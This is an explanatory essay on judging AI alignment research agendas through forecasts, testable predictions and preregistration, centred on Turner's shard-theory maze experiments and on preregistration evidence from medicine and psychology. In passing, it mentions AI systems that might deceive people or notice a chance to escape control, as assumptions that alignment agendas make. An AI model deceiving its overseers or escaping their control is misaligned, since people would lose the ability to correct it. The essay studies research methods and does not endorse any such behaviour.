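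Alexander thinks that AI safety funders would take good automated forecasts seriously, and he has begun to model parts of grantmaking himself. In *Open Thread 456*, from October 2026, he asked readers who know the field how much they value each of about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety. A second version of the survey asks them to predict his own answers, so that he can tell real differences in outlook from carelessly chosen numbers. As in tailcalled's markets, people forecast one person's judgement, but Alexander uses the forecasts to check the survey rather than as verdicts. The weights from the survey are not predictions, but a funder could combine them with forecasts of what each agenda is likely to achieve.

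There is little sign yet that easier forecasting has led to better questions. The same open thread mentions a real-money market on AI where people can bet on companies' share prices and revenues and on an index of AI capabilities. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the chance that the leading AI companies lose most of their value within two years, and one commenter suggests asking an AI forecaster to estimate it. The answer matters a good deal to funders whose money is tied up in those companies, but it won't help them choose between research agendas.

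An earlier *Long list of AI questions* urged Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, to use the listed questions in forecasting and research projects. It marks some questions as suitable for a forecasting tournament and others as impossible to settle with reasonable effort, but says the line between the two is fairly arbitrary. Questions about an agenda's deepest assumptions are likely to be among the hardest to settle.

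### Whether today's systems can test an agenda

Some alignment researchers think asking for predictions is a mistake in principle, at least for now. *Disagreements about Alignment* contrasts the field with physics, where scientists whose theories predict different results can run an experiment to test them. Rival alignment agendas may make different predictions only about AI systems at least as capable as humans across many kinds of task. If researchers have to get alignment right on the first such system, the evidence may come too late to be useful.

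How serious this problem is depends on how much researchers can learn about stronger AI systems by testing weaker ones, and they disagree about that too. The most optimistic think that a method that works on weaker systems will work on stronger ones, so alignment is an ordinary science. The most pessimistic think that a method's success on weaker systems is no evidence that it will work on stronger ones, because the dangerous behaviour depends on abilities that weaker systems lack, such as planning far ahead or noticing a chance to escape control. Both sides might then be equally confident that next year's models will pass some safety test, so a pass would favour neither.

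The usual reply is that a theory of learning or agency must have some consequences now, because learners and agents already exist. In one online exchange, a defender of the pessimistic view pointed to humans as proof that general intelligence is possible. A critic answered that the theory must then have testable consequences for people. For example, if one general method underlies all human thinking, brain scans of people doing very different tasks might look more alike than they would if rival theories were true. The defender agreed that something like this could work but was unsure how to set it up. He said he was unhappy that he could offer only hard-to-check predictions, and blamed the subject matter.

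*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Teixeira and colleagues, is the best example in favour of the reply. It started from a theory of ideal prediction. For example, a machine might have three hidden states and print symbols with different probabilities in each. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the state, but can assign a probability to each of the three and update them after every symbol. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

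The researchers predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this fractal pattern in its internal activity, and then found it there. Simplex (2025), the organisation that pursues the agenda, stresses that the pattern is not visible in the training data or in the machine that produced the data. It is a new fact of the kind Lakatos wanted, though nobody asked rival researchers beforehand how likely they thought it was. Outsiders can calculate the fractal from the machine's probabilities, so the researchers had little room to adjust the prediction to fit the result. As with Einstein and Mercury, the exact date of the prediction therefore matters less than it would for one stated only in words.

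Other agendas could make predictions of this sort. Wentworth gives the example of a gas in *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly accounts of his agenda. The gas's chaotic motion soon wipes out almost all information about where the molecules started, and only a few quantities, such as the total energy, remain useful for prediction. If concepts like energy are natural in this sense, very different networks trained on the same gas should all represent energy. Researchers could test that this year. Byrnes's Brain-Like AGI agenda has consequences for neuroscience, because his theory is partly about how innate drives shape what the brain learns. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes his recent sketch of human social instincts as huge progress, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his general approach, but neither the sketch nor the endorsement is yet a confirmed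 prediction.

As the reply says, most agendas can be asked for a prediction now, but testing it often provides less evidence than a funder needs. The fractal result supports a claim about what small transformers learn from simple sequences. The researchers hope the theory will help make AI safe, but that depends on further steps the experiment did not test. A successful test on gases would similarly leave open whether networks share more complicated concepts, such as human values. In both cases, someone could accept the result and still reject the agenda as a route to alignment.

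The reply fails altogether for an agenda whose main claim is that nothing relevant will happen until systems cross some threshold, because supporters of rival agendas expect the same results up to that point. It is also weak for infrabayesianism, which is mostly mathematics about how an ideal agent should reason. People can forecast whether someone will prove a theorem by a certain date, but a proof doesn't show that the theorem applies to any real AI. At least one proponent of infrabayesianism holds that researchers need to complete the theory of agents before they can be confident which approaches are promising, and won't discuss publicly how to build practical versions for fear that doing so might be dangerous. If that fear is justified, a funder who insisted on public predictions would be asking researchers to disclose what they should keep private.

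Even so, the pessimists should not be completely exempt. If today's results can't count against an agenda, its supporters should stop citing them in its favour. Pessimists could also say in advance which abilities they think make the difference, and results from models with those abilities would then count. *Disagreements about Alignment* recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their agendas and try to agree on which agendas would help if they succeeded. Arb Research has made a start by listing assumptions for some of the agendas it surveys. For the common approach of repeatedly correcting a model's behaviour, the assumptions include that progress will be fairly smooth and that deceiving people will be hard for models without practice. Researchers can already test each new model for the abilities involved in the second assumption.

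## Turning a programme's claims into questions that can be settled

Once an alignment agenda's members have stated their assumptions, they still need questions that someone can answer yes or no by a known date. They can write them in six steps:

1. List the hard core and the auxiliary assumptions.
2. For each candidate prediction, write out the chain of reasoning from the hard core to the outcome, and mark its weakest link.
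3. Sort the predictions into consequences of the hard core, consequences of auxiliary assumptions alone, and output milestones such as papers or proofs.
4. Write down what rivals would expect.
5. Write the resolution criteria, with a date, a judge and a rule for cancelling the question.
6. Name the abandonment conditions, and say which claim each one would remove.

A questionnaire that the alignment researcher Alex Turner published in 2023 is a good example. His team got some of these steps right and skipped others, and many of the answers came within two weeks.

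### The maze questionnaire

Turner and Quintin Pope started shard theory, which predicts that training produces context-dependent drives, called shards. To look for shards, Turner's team studied a neural network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through a maze. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and picks the mouse's next move. In training, the mouse started at the bottom left, the cheese was somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, and the network got a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese. The network learned to reach it reliably. When researchers then put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed the turning and continued towards the top-right corner. Turner's team called the square where the two routes split a decision square.

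Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) after the team had finished its first round of experiments but before it had published the results. He asked readers for several dozen probabilities, preferably in public comments, so that they could later check what they had really expected. The team's members had recorded their own predictions during the project. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

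In March, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent of the mazes with a decision square. The team had also looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes to turn the picture into a move. Halfway through the network, these numbers form 128 grids, and in eleven of them the high values track the cheese's position. The team could often draw the mouse to a spot they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in these grids.

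The table gives five of the questionnaire's items in shortened form, with the probabilities that readers gave in the comments.

| Item | Readers' probabilities (%) | What the team reported | What a YES would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has several goals, active in different contexts | 15, 20, 60 | Yes, in the team's judgement | The hard core |
| The team will conclude that there are at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner | 60, 60, 65, 70, 85 | Broadly yes, but the goals are "richer" than these two | The hard core, if the team judges well |
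| Some influences on the mouse's choices are easy to read and change | 50, 65, 90, 90 | Yes | Any view on which the network tracks the cheese |
| Editing at most 0.1% of activations by hand can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 10, 20, 20, 60, 62 | Partly, with no figure that settles it | The editing method |
| A simple formula can recover the cheese's position from activations halfway through, with over 70% accuracy | 60, 60, 60, 70, 80, 80 | Not in the March results | An auxiliary assumption |

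### From the hard core to the outcome

In a comment on the results, Turner listed what he took to be shard theory's claims. Three of them can serve as its hard core: that a trained system has several goals, active in different contexts; that which goal is active depends on how closely the situation resembles those in which the system was rewarded; and that each goal consists of smaller parts that researchers can change separately.

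The team also needed the auxiliary assumption that the network was good enough at mazes for its failures to reveal its goals rather than a lack of skill. It had to assume, too, that findings about a small maze network carry over to the systems that alignment researchers worry about. A funder would care most about this second assumption, but no item in the questionnaire tests it.

For the second step, take the one behavioural experiment that Turner proposed before the project began. He wanted to know whether the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the walk is no shorter. The chain behind this prediction runs roughly as follows:

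- The network pursues cheese more strongly in situations like those in which it earned rewards (hard core).
- In training, when the mouse turned towards the cheese, the cheese was nearly always close.
- The network responds to straight-line closeness as well as to the number of steps.
- A statistical analysis of random mazes can tell the two kinds of closeness apart.

The statistics turned out to be the weakest part. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer (2023) found a correlation of 0.886 between the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese and the number of steps. By the standard formula, 1 / (1 − 0.886²), this makes the variance of each estimated effect about 4.65 times what it would be if the two measures were uncorrelated, and the margin of error about 2.2 times as wide. The team had announced the straight-line effect as one of its main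 findings. Grietzer now called the evidence for it weak, because leaving straight-line distance out of the analysis of a second batch of 10,000 runs did not reduce accuracy.

The team was more confident again in October, when *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reported the effect as real and mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions. The effect may well be real, but if it had not appeared at all, the team could fairly have blamed the statistics and kept the programme's hard core.

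A prediction is a weaker test when a long chain of assumptions links it to the programme's hard core. Suppose the hard core is right, the other three links hold with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the outcome occurs only if all of them hold. The outcome then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. If rivals put it at 0.2, a hit has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and a miss one of about 0.7 (0.57 / 0.8). A funder who started at even odds would still give the hard core about a 42 per cent chance of being right after a miss.

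Researchers can reduce the problem by testing their weakest assumption separately, or by stating what they expect if it is false. A reader of Turner's questionnaire asked whether the team had written predictions of the form "If my assumption x holds, I expect" one result, and a different result if it doesn't. Without that, the reader pointed out, researchers can explain away a wrong prediction and keep whichever assumptions they like best. Adding the second prediction takes little work, and the team should have done it for at least its main predictions.

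### Three kinds of prediction

Only predictions that follow from an agenda's hard core test its central claims, and there are fewer of these than there appear to be. In the table, only the items about several goals and about two sub-policies qualify. The item about recovering the cheese's position follows from an auxiliary assumption, that the network tracks the cheese, and any competent observer could have answered it. One reader gave 80 per cent to a stricter version simply because the cheese is a different colour from everything else and the network needs its location.

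The item about readable influences is harder to judge. After the results came out, a commenter suggested that the grids the team had edited might hold only the network's belief about where the cheese is. If so, a mouse whose one fixed goal was to reach the cheese would also go to the wrong square after such an edit. Turner replied that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is counts as redirecting its motivation, because any motivation has to consist of simpler parts like these. That may be a good way to think about motivation, but it means the successful edits fit both a network with many goals and a network with one, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

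Items about what a team will manage to do, such as steering the mouse by hand, depend partly on the team's skill and patience. A NO might mean only that the researchers ran out of time.

Output milestones show productivity. A prediction market soon opened on whether the post reporting the March results would make the top fifty in its forum's yearly review. Like the measures Geodesic used to choose between projects, a YES would show that people valued the work. Funders have good reason to ask for milestones, because a group that never finishes anything can't test anything, but they should leave milestones out of any score meant to show whether the agenda is right.

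### What rivals would expect

The straight-line prediction looked novel to Turner and colleagues because they were comparing shard theory with one particular rival, which they called classic reasoning about reinforcement learning (training by reward). On that reasoning, a trained network's behaviour should depend only on how many steps away a reward is. But one reader of the questionnaire expected straight-line distance to matter and walking distance not to, for a reason unrelated to shards. The network is convolutional, meaning that it processes a picture in small neighbouring patches, so it should easily learn a rule like "go to the cheese when it is nearby". Another reader, who filled in the questionnaire's detailed appendix, gave the straight-line effect a 70 per cent chance. Since both readers already thought the effect likely, confirming it could do very little to favour shard theory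 over their views.

Turner later wrote that the results falsified the very confident version of the view that training selects for reward-maximising goals. A commenter asked whether anybody held that version. Refuting a view that nobody holds achieves nothing, so a programme's members should write down what a real person expects, preferably in that person's own words. In this case, one respondent to the questionnaire had given a suitable rival prediction, with an 80 per cent chance that the network had a single objective and only a 15 per cent chance that it had several goals.

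The main evidence that the network has several goals should also be compared with a rival explanation. Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. They took this as evidence that the network's goals depend on context. The result is good evidence that the network doesn't choose at random, but a mouse that always valued the cheese and the corner at the same fixed amounts, and disliked long walks, would also be predictable from distances. Grietzer described a set of fixed values that might explain the two strongest effects. He doubted that this explanation would survive closer testing, but thought it deserved a fair trial.

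### Three ways of settling a question

A measured result is the most precise way to settle a question. Anyone with the network and the code can count how often the mouse reaches the cheese, and the answer does not depend on what they think of shard theory. A measurement can still be irrelevant, since counting how often the mouse reaches the cheese provides little evidence about goals. It can also be biased if researchers choose what to measure after seeing some data.

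The team's test of the eleven cheese-tracking grids is an example. The researchers replaced the numbers in those grids with numbers from another maze. If the grids carry only the cheese's location, the swap should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. In March the team reported that the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a different place and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Turner found this a bit weaker than he would have expected. In October the team reported that the swap changed the most likely move at a decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11 per cent when it was in the same place, which raised the ratio from 1.4 to 3.6. The later measure is probably better, since a reader had already pointed out that an average can hide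 important changes among many trivial ones. But the team had already seen the first result, and the second would be stronger evidence if the team had named the measure beforehand.

A proxy is a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure. It can be just as precise, but its relevance depends on how closely it tracks the real thing, and a programme's members can choose one that makes their results look better. To settle the item about steering the mouse, someone would have to count the mazes in which it reaches the target. Mini and colleagues instead calculated the average probability of a correct step on the direct route to the target, which was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. That average is useful for comparing the two methods of editing, but it doesn't show how often the mouse arrives. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse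 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after some wandering. When a reader asked about particular corners, Turner guessed that steering worked about half the time for the top left and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right, and said that he hadn't run the statistics. His guesses suggest that the answer is NO, unless places near the top right are enough to count as "a range of" destinations.

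A named judge can rule directly on what people want to know, including things that nobody can yet measure, such as whether a network has two sub-policies. But judges are the least precise of the three and the easiest to bias. Two items in the questionnaire began with "We will conclude that", which made the team itself the judge. One reader refused to give numbers for either item and wrote "conclude what you want". Another asked what the phrase meant. A third gave a 60 per cent probability that the team would conclude there were two sub-policies, or 85 per cent if "roughly" pursuing the cheese could mean pursuing it only when it was near the corner.

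These complaints were justified. Turner and colleagues admitted that they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed mazes that did not fit as exceptions until they noticed the mistake shortly before publishing. Their conclusion may still be right. A follow-up, *Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023), found an edit that draws the mouse towards the corner and showed that it can be combined, within limits, with one that makes the mouse ignore the cheese. But the outcome of a bet on the team's conclusion would have depended partly on how soon the team noticed its error.

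For most questions, a measured result is best if it is close enough to the claim, and a judge from outside the programme should decide only what is left. If two or three judges rule separately, their disagreements also show how vague the question was.

Every question also needs a rule for cancelling it. Turner said afterwards that the team had no answers to some of the items, and that he had included some so that readers could not guess what the team had found. That was reasonable, but nobody can score a forecast on an unanswered item, and readers did not know which items would count. A simple rule would be to cancel any item that has no published answer by a stated date, and to list the cancelled items alongside the settled ones.

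### Abandonment conditions

An earlier *team shard status report* contains an abandonment condition for shard theory. The team had trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, and planned to change the levels to find out whether the agent valued only coins, a few of the things that had accompanied coins in training, or all of them. According to the report, shard theory "mostly bets" on all of them and would be "very nearly falsified" if the agent valued only coins.

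The team deserves credit for naming a result that would count so heavily against its own theory. But that result was unlikely whichever view one held. Earlier researchers had already found a CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand end of the level instead of fetching the coin, and a team member admitted in the comments that the team had not considered this enough when planning. The earlier finding suggested that the agent would value only a few things, but nobody said what would follow if it did. The team also staked the whole theory on the result, when it could have named a single claim to give up. It decided to switch to text-based games before it had reported an answer.

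A better condition would be a result that critics expect. One commenter on the status report thought any machine-learning researcher would expect a weak model to follow rough proxies for its reward. If shard theory was false, he expected it to fail because smarter models would drop those proxies. After the maze results, another critic made this specific by offering even odds that an agent trained on the same mazes with a newer method, DreamerV3, would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. He gave a one-in-five chance that it would do so in more than 99 per cent. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second.

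The figure of 99 per cent could serve as a condition for abandoning the claim that capable agents keep several competing goals after training of this kind. It would not apply to shard theory's claims about language models, because Turner thought the experiment would do little to support or weaken them. The team should set a separate abandonment condition for those claims at the same time. Otherwise it could dismiss every failure as concerning some other part of the theory.

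### A poor item rewritten

The item about two sub-policies was meant to show whether the network's priorities change with the context. Grietzer pointed out a difference that someone could measure. A mouse that gives the cheese and the corner fixed values, and discounts both for the time it takes to reach them, should choose almost alike in two mazes where the walks are equally long. If straight-line closeness activates the cheese goal, the mouse should favour the cheese more when it looks closer. A better item would be:

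- **Outcome:** Take 500 pairs of random mazes of the same size. Within a pair, the cheese is in the same square and the walks from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner are equally long, but in one maze the decision square is at least four squares closer to the cheese in a straight line. In at least 60 per cent of pairs, the network gives the move towards the cheese a higher probability in that maze.
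- **Date and judge:** By 30 June 2023, a named researcher outside the team runs the published code.
- **Cancelled if:** The first million random mazes contain fewer than 500 such pairs.
- **Rivals:** If only walking distance matters, the share should be about 50 per cent. People who expect convolutional networks to favour nearby objects also say YES.
- **Abandonment condition:** Below 55 per cent, the team gives up the claim that straight-line closeness activates the cheese goal.

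Matching the walks removes the correlation that spoiled the original analysis. The item also uses the probability of the first move, because a longer walk gives the mouse more chances to go wrong for reasons unrelated to its goals. If only walking distance mattered, the share would reach 60 per cent by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

The new item still can't distinguish shard theory from the explanation of the reader who expected the same effect because the network is convolutional. To test between them, the team could ask the same question about a network of a different design. Shard theorists have sometimes claimed that a network's design has relatively little influence on the values it learns, so they should expect the effect in that network too, while the reader's argument gives no reason to expect it there.

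### Shard theory since 2023

The maze project's best-known legacy is a method now called activation engineering, which changes a network's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations. The team first used it to make the mouse ignore the cheese. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had altered its activations. Turner then returned to the March results and claimed credit for having assigned, in January 2023, a 60 per cent probability that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

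Turner published the number at the time, so readers can compare the claim with the record. The original prediction was that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. He did give it 60 per cent, after seeing the method work on only a few mazes. He lowered this to 35 per cent on 4 March and raised it to 65 per cent on 9 March, after further results. He deserves credit for seeing the method's promise early, though his team's post cites previous work that had changed the style of a language model's sentences in a similar way. The original wording can't settle whether a chatbot preoccupied with a bridge has had its values modified.

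The method's success is also weak evidence for shard theory's hard core, since the method would work on a network with one goal if researchers could find the right activations to change. Turner says he would not have tried the project or its edits without the theory, and Lakatos would have counted that in favour of the programme's plan. The agenda's general standing is less clear, and the low price in tailcalled's market does not settle it. Turner thought that working out how much credit the theory deserved would depend on checking the predictions and reasoning he had recorded in advance, but the March post contains only a few of them.

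## Registering predictions and keeping them fixed

Registering predictions removes most of the need to trust that nobody reworded them, dropped the ones that failed or wrote some after seeing the results. Turner's team wrote down predictions throughout the maze project, but outsiders can check only the few that it later published, so a reader would need that trust to use the rest as evidence.

### How registration works

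In the simplest case, researchers upload a document to a registry, which dates it and keeps a copy they can't edit. Psychologists mostly use the Open Science Framework (OSF). Researchers running American drug trials use ClinicalTrials.gov, a government registry. Anyone can later compare the registered document with the published paper, so a team can't rewrite its prediction without being noticed. The comparison also exposes hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers find a pattern in their data and then write as if they had designed the study to look for it.

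Researchers who don't want rivals to see their plans can set an embargo, which keeps the deposit private for a time. The OSF opens embargoed deposits after four years. Without such a limit, a team could hide its failures indefinitely.

A team can also keep a prediction private by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can recover the text from the string unless the text is very short. When the team releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. But a hash proves only that this file existed, and the team may also have hashed files with other predictions. Someone who publishes 32 hashes, one for each possible set of answers to five yes-or-no questions, will always have one file with all five answers right. Readers therefore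 need to know how many hashes a team has published.

Programmers often use Git, a system that stores each saved version of a project as a "commit". Git computes each commit's hash partly from the previous one, so altering an old version changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy will notice. A commit's date is less secure, because the author can set it to anything. A copy on a site that the author doesn't control is better evidence of when the prediction was made.

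Plans sometimes have to change, for example because a company withdraws the AI model that a team meant to test. The team should then leave the original deposit unchanged and add a dated amendment, giving the reason and stating whether anyone had seen results. Willroth and Atherton (2024) say they have reported changes in their own psychology papers in separate lists, tables, footnotes and remarks spread through the text. They think this variety makes changes hard for readers to find, and note that many researchers don't report their changes at all.

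A team that has registered a prediction can still leave a failure unpublished. Registered reports address this by having a journal's reviewers judge the question and method before the results exist. The journal then promises to publish the paper whatever the team finds, as long as the team follows the plan. The reviewers can also correct a weak test before the team runs it. But researchers have to wait for the reviewers before they start, which is a real disadvantage in a field where the model they want to study may be out of date in months.

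### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

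A heart trial measures many things, and before registration researchers could choose the main measure after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those teams could have made that measure the main one, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall. They could rule out some other explanations: the later trials, for instance, compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones. But they accepted that improvements in ordinary heart care since 2000 might have made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

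By a rough count from their tables, about half of the earlier trials had an intermediate sign such as blood pressure or artery width as their main outcome, compared with four of the later ones. This change doesn't explain the fall, because the share showing a benefit also dropped among trials that measured illness or death, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The timing of the registrations is a bigger problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its team registered it before publication, so some teams may have registered their main outcome years after they began. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell from these trials by how much.

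In psychology, Scheel and colleagues made a similar comparison in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), taking the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, looked directly for hypothesising after the results were known, and found some in standard papers but none in registered reports.

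Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration badge or prize with 193 related studies that had not been preregistered. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. A likely reason is that badges go to published papers, so the comparison misses negative results that were never published. If so, a journal's promise to publish whatever the result does more to get negative results into print than depositing the predictions does.

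Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, is an unusual test of registration because most scientists think there is nothing to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies on an early parapsychology registry with unregistered ones published in the same period. Of the registered studies, 16 per cent had significant results, compared with 46.6 per cent of the others. Researchers had chosen whether to register, so the more careful or more sceptical ones may have done so more often. Even so, many of the unregistered studies' significant results are probably false positives, and the gap is in the direction that advocates of registration would predict.

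### How registration fails

Researchers often depart from their registered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers. Only 15 of the studies had fully followed their plans. Many departures are harmless, and some improve a study, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* found that undisclosed changes were frequent and mainly affected how researchers collected data, which statistical models they used and which cases they left out. Changing any of these can turn a failed prediction into a successful one.

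The same research found that many plans lacked detail, which makes departures from them harder to detect. If an alignment team registers only that "larger models will show more signs of deception", it can choose the models and the signs later and still claim to have followed its plan. Longer registration forms typically produced plans that other researchers could reproduce more easily, so a registry can reduce this problem by adding questions to its form.

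Some journals have made matters worse by rewarding papers simply for being preregistered. Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread* warns that treating preregistration as a gold standard may encourage poor behaviour while researchers are still under pressure to publish. *Psychological Science*, the first journal to award badges for preregistration, has dropped them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*, the journal's editors will instead examine more closely how much freedom researchers had in their analyses, whether or not they preregistered.

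Researchers also register studies and never publish them. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* sampled 169 studies registered on the OSF up to November 2017. At least four years later, only 104 had public results. The paper estimated that 5,316 of the 9,172 studies in the whole registry had public results, which leaves about 3,900 without. The reasons researchers gave most often for not sharing were practical problems, such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results. These reasons may overlap, since people find time more easily for a result they like.

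One embarrassing failure involved some of preregistration's leading advocates. In September 2024, a journal retracted *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024). The paper had tested 16 new findings, reported that 86 per cent of attempts to repeat them succeeded, and credited rigorous practices, including preregistration and large samples. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) replicated about 49 per cent of 164 papers from 2009 to 2018. Without the retraction, this contrast would have made a strong case for those practices.

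According to the retraction notice, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, although the paper stated that they had. They had also chosen some of the outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. One of the critics whose complaint led to the investigation added that the project had originally been about the tendency of some findings to shrink each time researchers repeat them. The researchers disputed at least some of the objections.

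The computer scientist Jessica reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation and discusses it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The paper claimed that the researchers had also preregistered their pilot studies, the early trials in which they first found the 16 effects, but she found only a handful of these registrations in the project's public files. She concluded that people should preregister if they find it useful but should not expect it to produce solid science.

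The public files helped critics catch the problem. But two peer reviewers had complained about missing information on the pilots well before publication, and the journal published the paper anyway. A registry does little good unless someone is responsible for reading it, so a funder that asks researchers to register predictions should also pay someone to compare what they deposit with what they later claim.

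### Weak theories

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and six colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model closely matches what the theory implies. If the match is poor, even a successful preregistered prediction provides little support for the theory. They also see little reason to expect that preregistration will help researchers develop better theories. Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, add that science should reward good arguments instead of promoting any one method.

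In a related complaint, Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* argues that psychologists can't improve their theories and their registrations together because, in practice, work on one takes time away from the other.

Defenders such as the Dutch psychologist Daniël Lakens reply that preregistration is meant only to let other researchers judge how severe a test was, not to improve theories. Severity, in Mayo's sense, is how likely a false hypothesis would have been to fail the test. Defenders also point out that the critics contradict one another, since some think a good theory leaves researchers no room to adjust their analysis and others think existing theories are too weak to test at all. It is hard to name a theory that settles every choice in an analysis, down to which data points to exclude. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant,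 at Best”*, a reply to an early version of the paper by Szollosi and colleagues, notes that even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. Its author nonetheless agreed with most of the critics' main arguments.

The SIPS conference talk *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025) makes the reply that matters most to funders, which is that few people have the skill and time to work out whether a theory is strong and what it predicts. Registration gives everyone else something they can check without repeating the theorist's reasoning.

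The critics are right that a register, however honest, is useless for judging a hard core if the predictions in it don't follow from that hard core. This problem is serious for alignment agendas, because their hard cores are mostly verbal and loosely tied to any experiment. Researchers should therefore register each prediction along with the reasoning that leads from the hard core to the predicted outcome. Registration won't strengthen that reasoning, but it will let readers see how weak it is.

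### Registration in AI research

Machine-learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted papers based on proposals, before the researchers had run the experiments. Most machine-learning papers still include their results when they go to reviewers.

Aaron Scher considered a registry for alignment experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans in advance, and a linked journal that welcomed negative results would guarantee publication. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments, and automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small results that no person would have time to read.

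Scher nevertheless decided that the database was probably not a good idea. It would need good reviewers, who might have better uses for their time, because without them nobody could tell whether an experiment had failed only because the team did it badly. Some companies would keep their work private. Listing dangerous research would draw attention to it, while leaving it out might create an obvious gap for a novice to fill. Scher suspected that this last argument was too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field. As cheaper alternatives, he suggested small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

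His doubts about cost seem reasonable for a registry of every experiment, but less so for a registry of perhaps ten important predictions per agenda, which a funder could require as a condition of a grant.

A new journal for alignment research, which planned to take its first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, is unlikely to start accepting papers on the basis of their experimental design soon. When a reader of its announcement asked about this, one of the organisers replied that the editorial board would decide but that he personally considered it a low priority. He said the journal would concentrate on theory, which he expected to suffer less from selective publication than experimental psychology does. He compared the idea to preregistering numerical work in mathematics, and invited anyone who thought selective publication was a serious problem in alignment to make the case.

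That answer is fair for proofs but less convincing for experiments, which the journal also plans to accept when they bear on theory. Turner's team, for example, reported one measure of its maze edits in March and a different one, with a much clearer result, in October.

One researcher showed in 2026 how little effort registration can take. The researcher trained small transformers on material from seven areas, including board games, Bach's music and city streets, to test the hypothesis that a network keeps a fact in its internal activity if, and only if, predicting the next symbol requires that fact. The results from the first five areas seemed broadly to fit the hypothesis. For the last two, the researcher committed numerical predictions to a public Git repository before training the networks, and a prediction failed in each.

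The first test, registered on 27 May, used paths through mazes. To predict the next step, a network needs the current square and the goal, but not the starting square. The researcher therefore used a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from a network's activity, and predicted that its accuracy in identifying the starting square would be at most 0.10 higher in a trained network than in an untrained one. The accuracy was 0.20 in the trained network and 0.05 in the untrained one, a gap of about 0.15, which exceeded the predicted limit.

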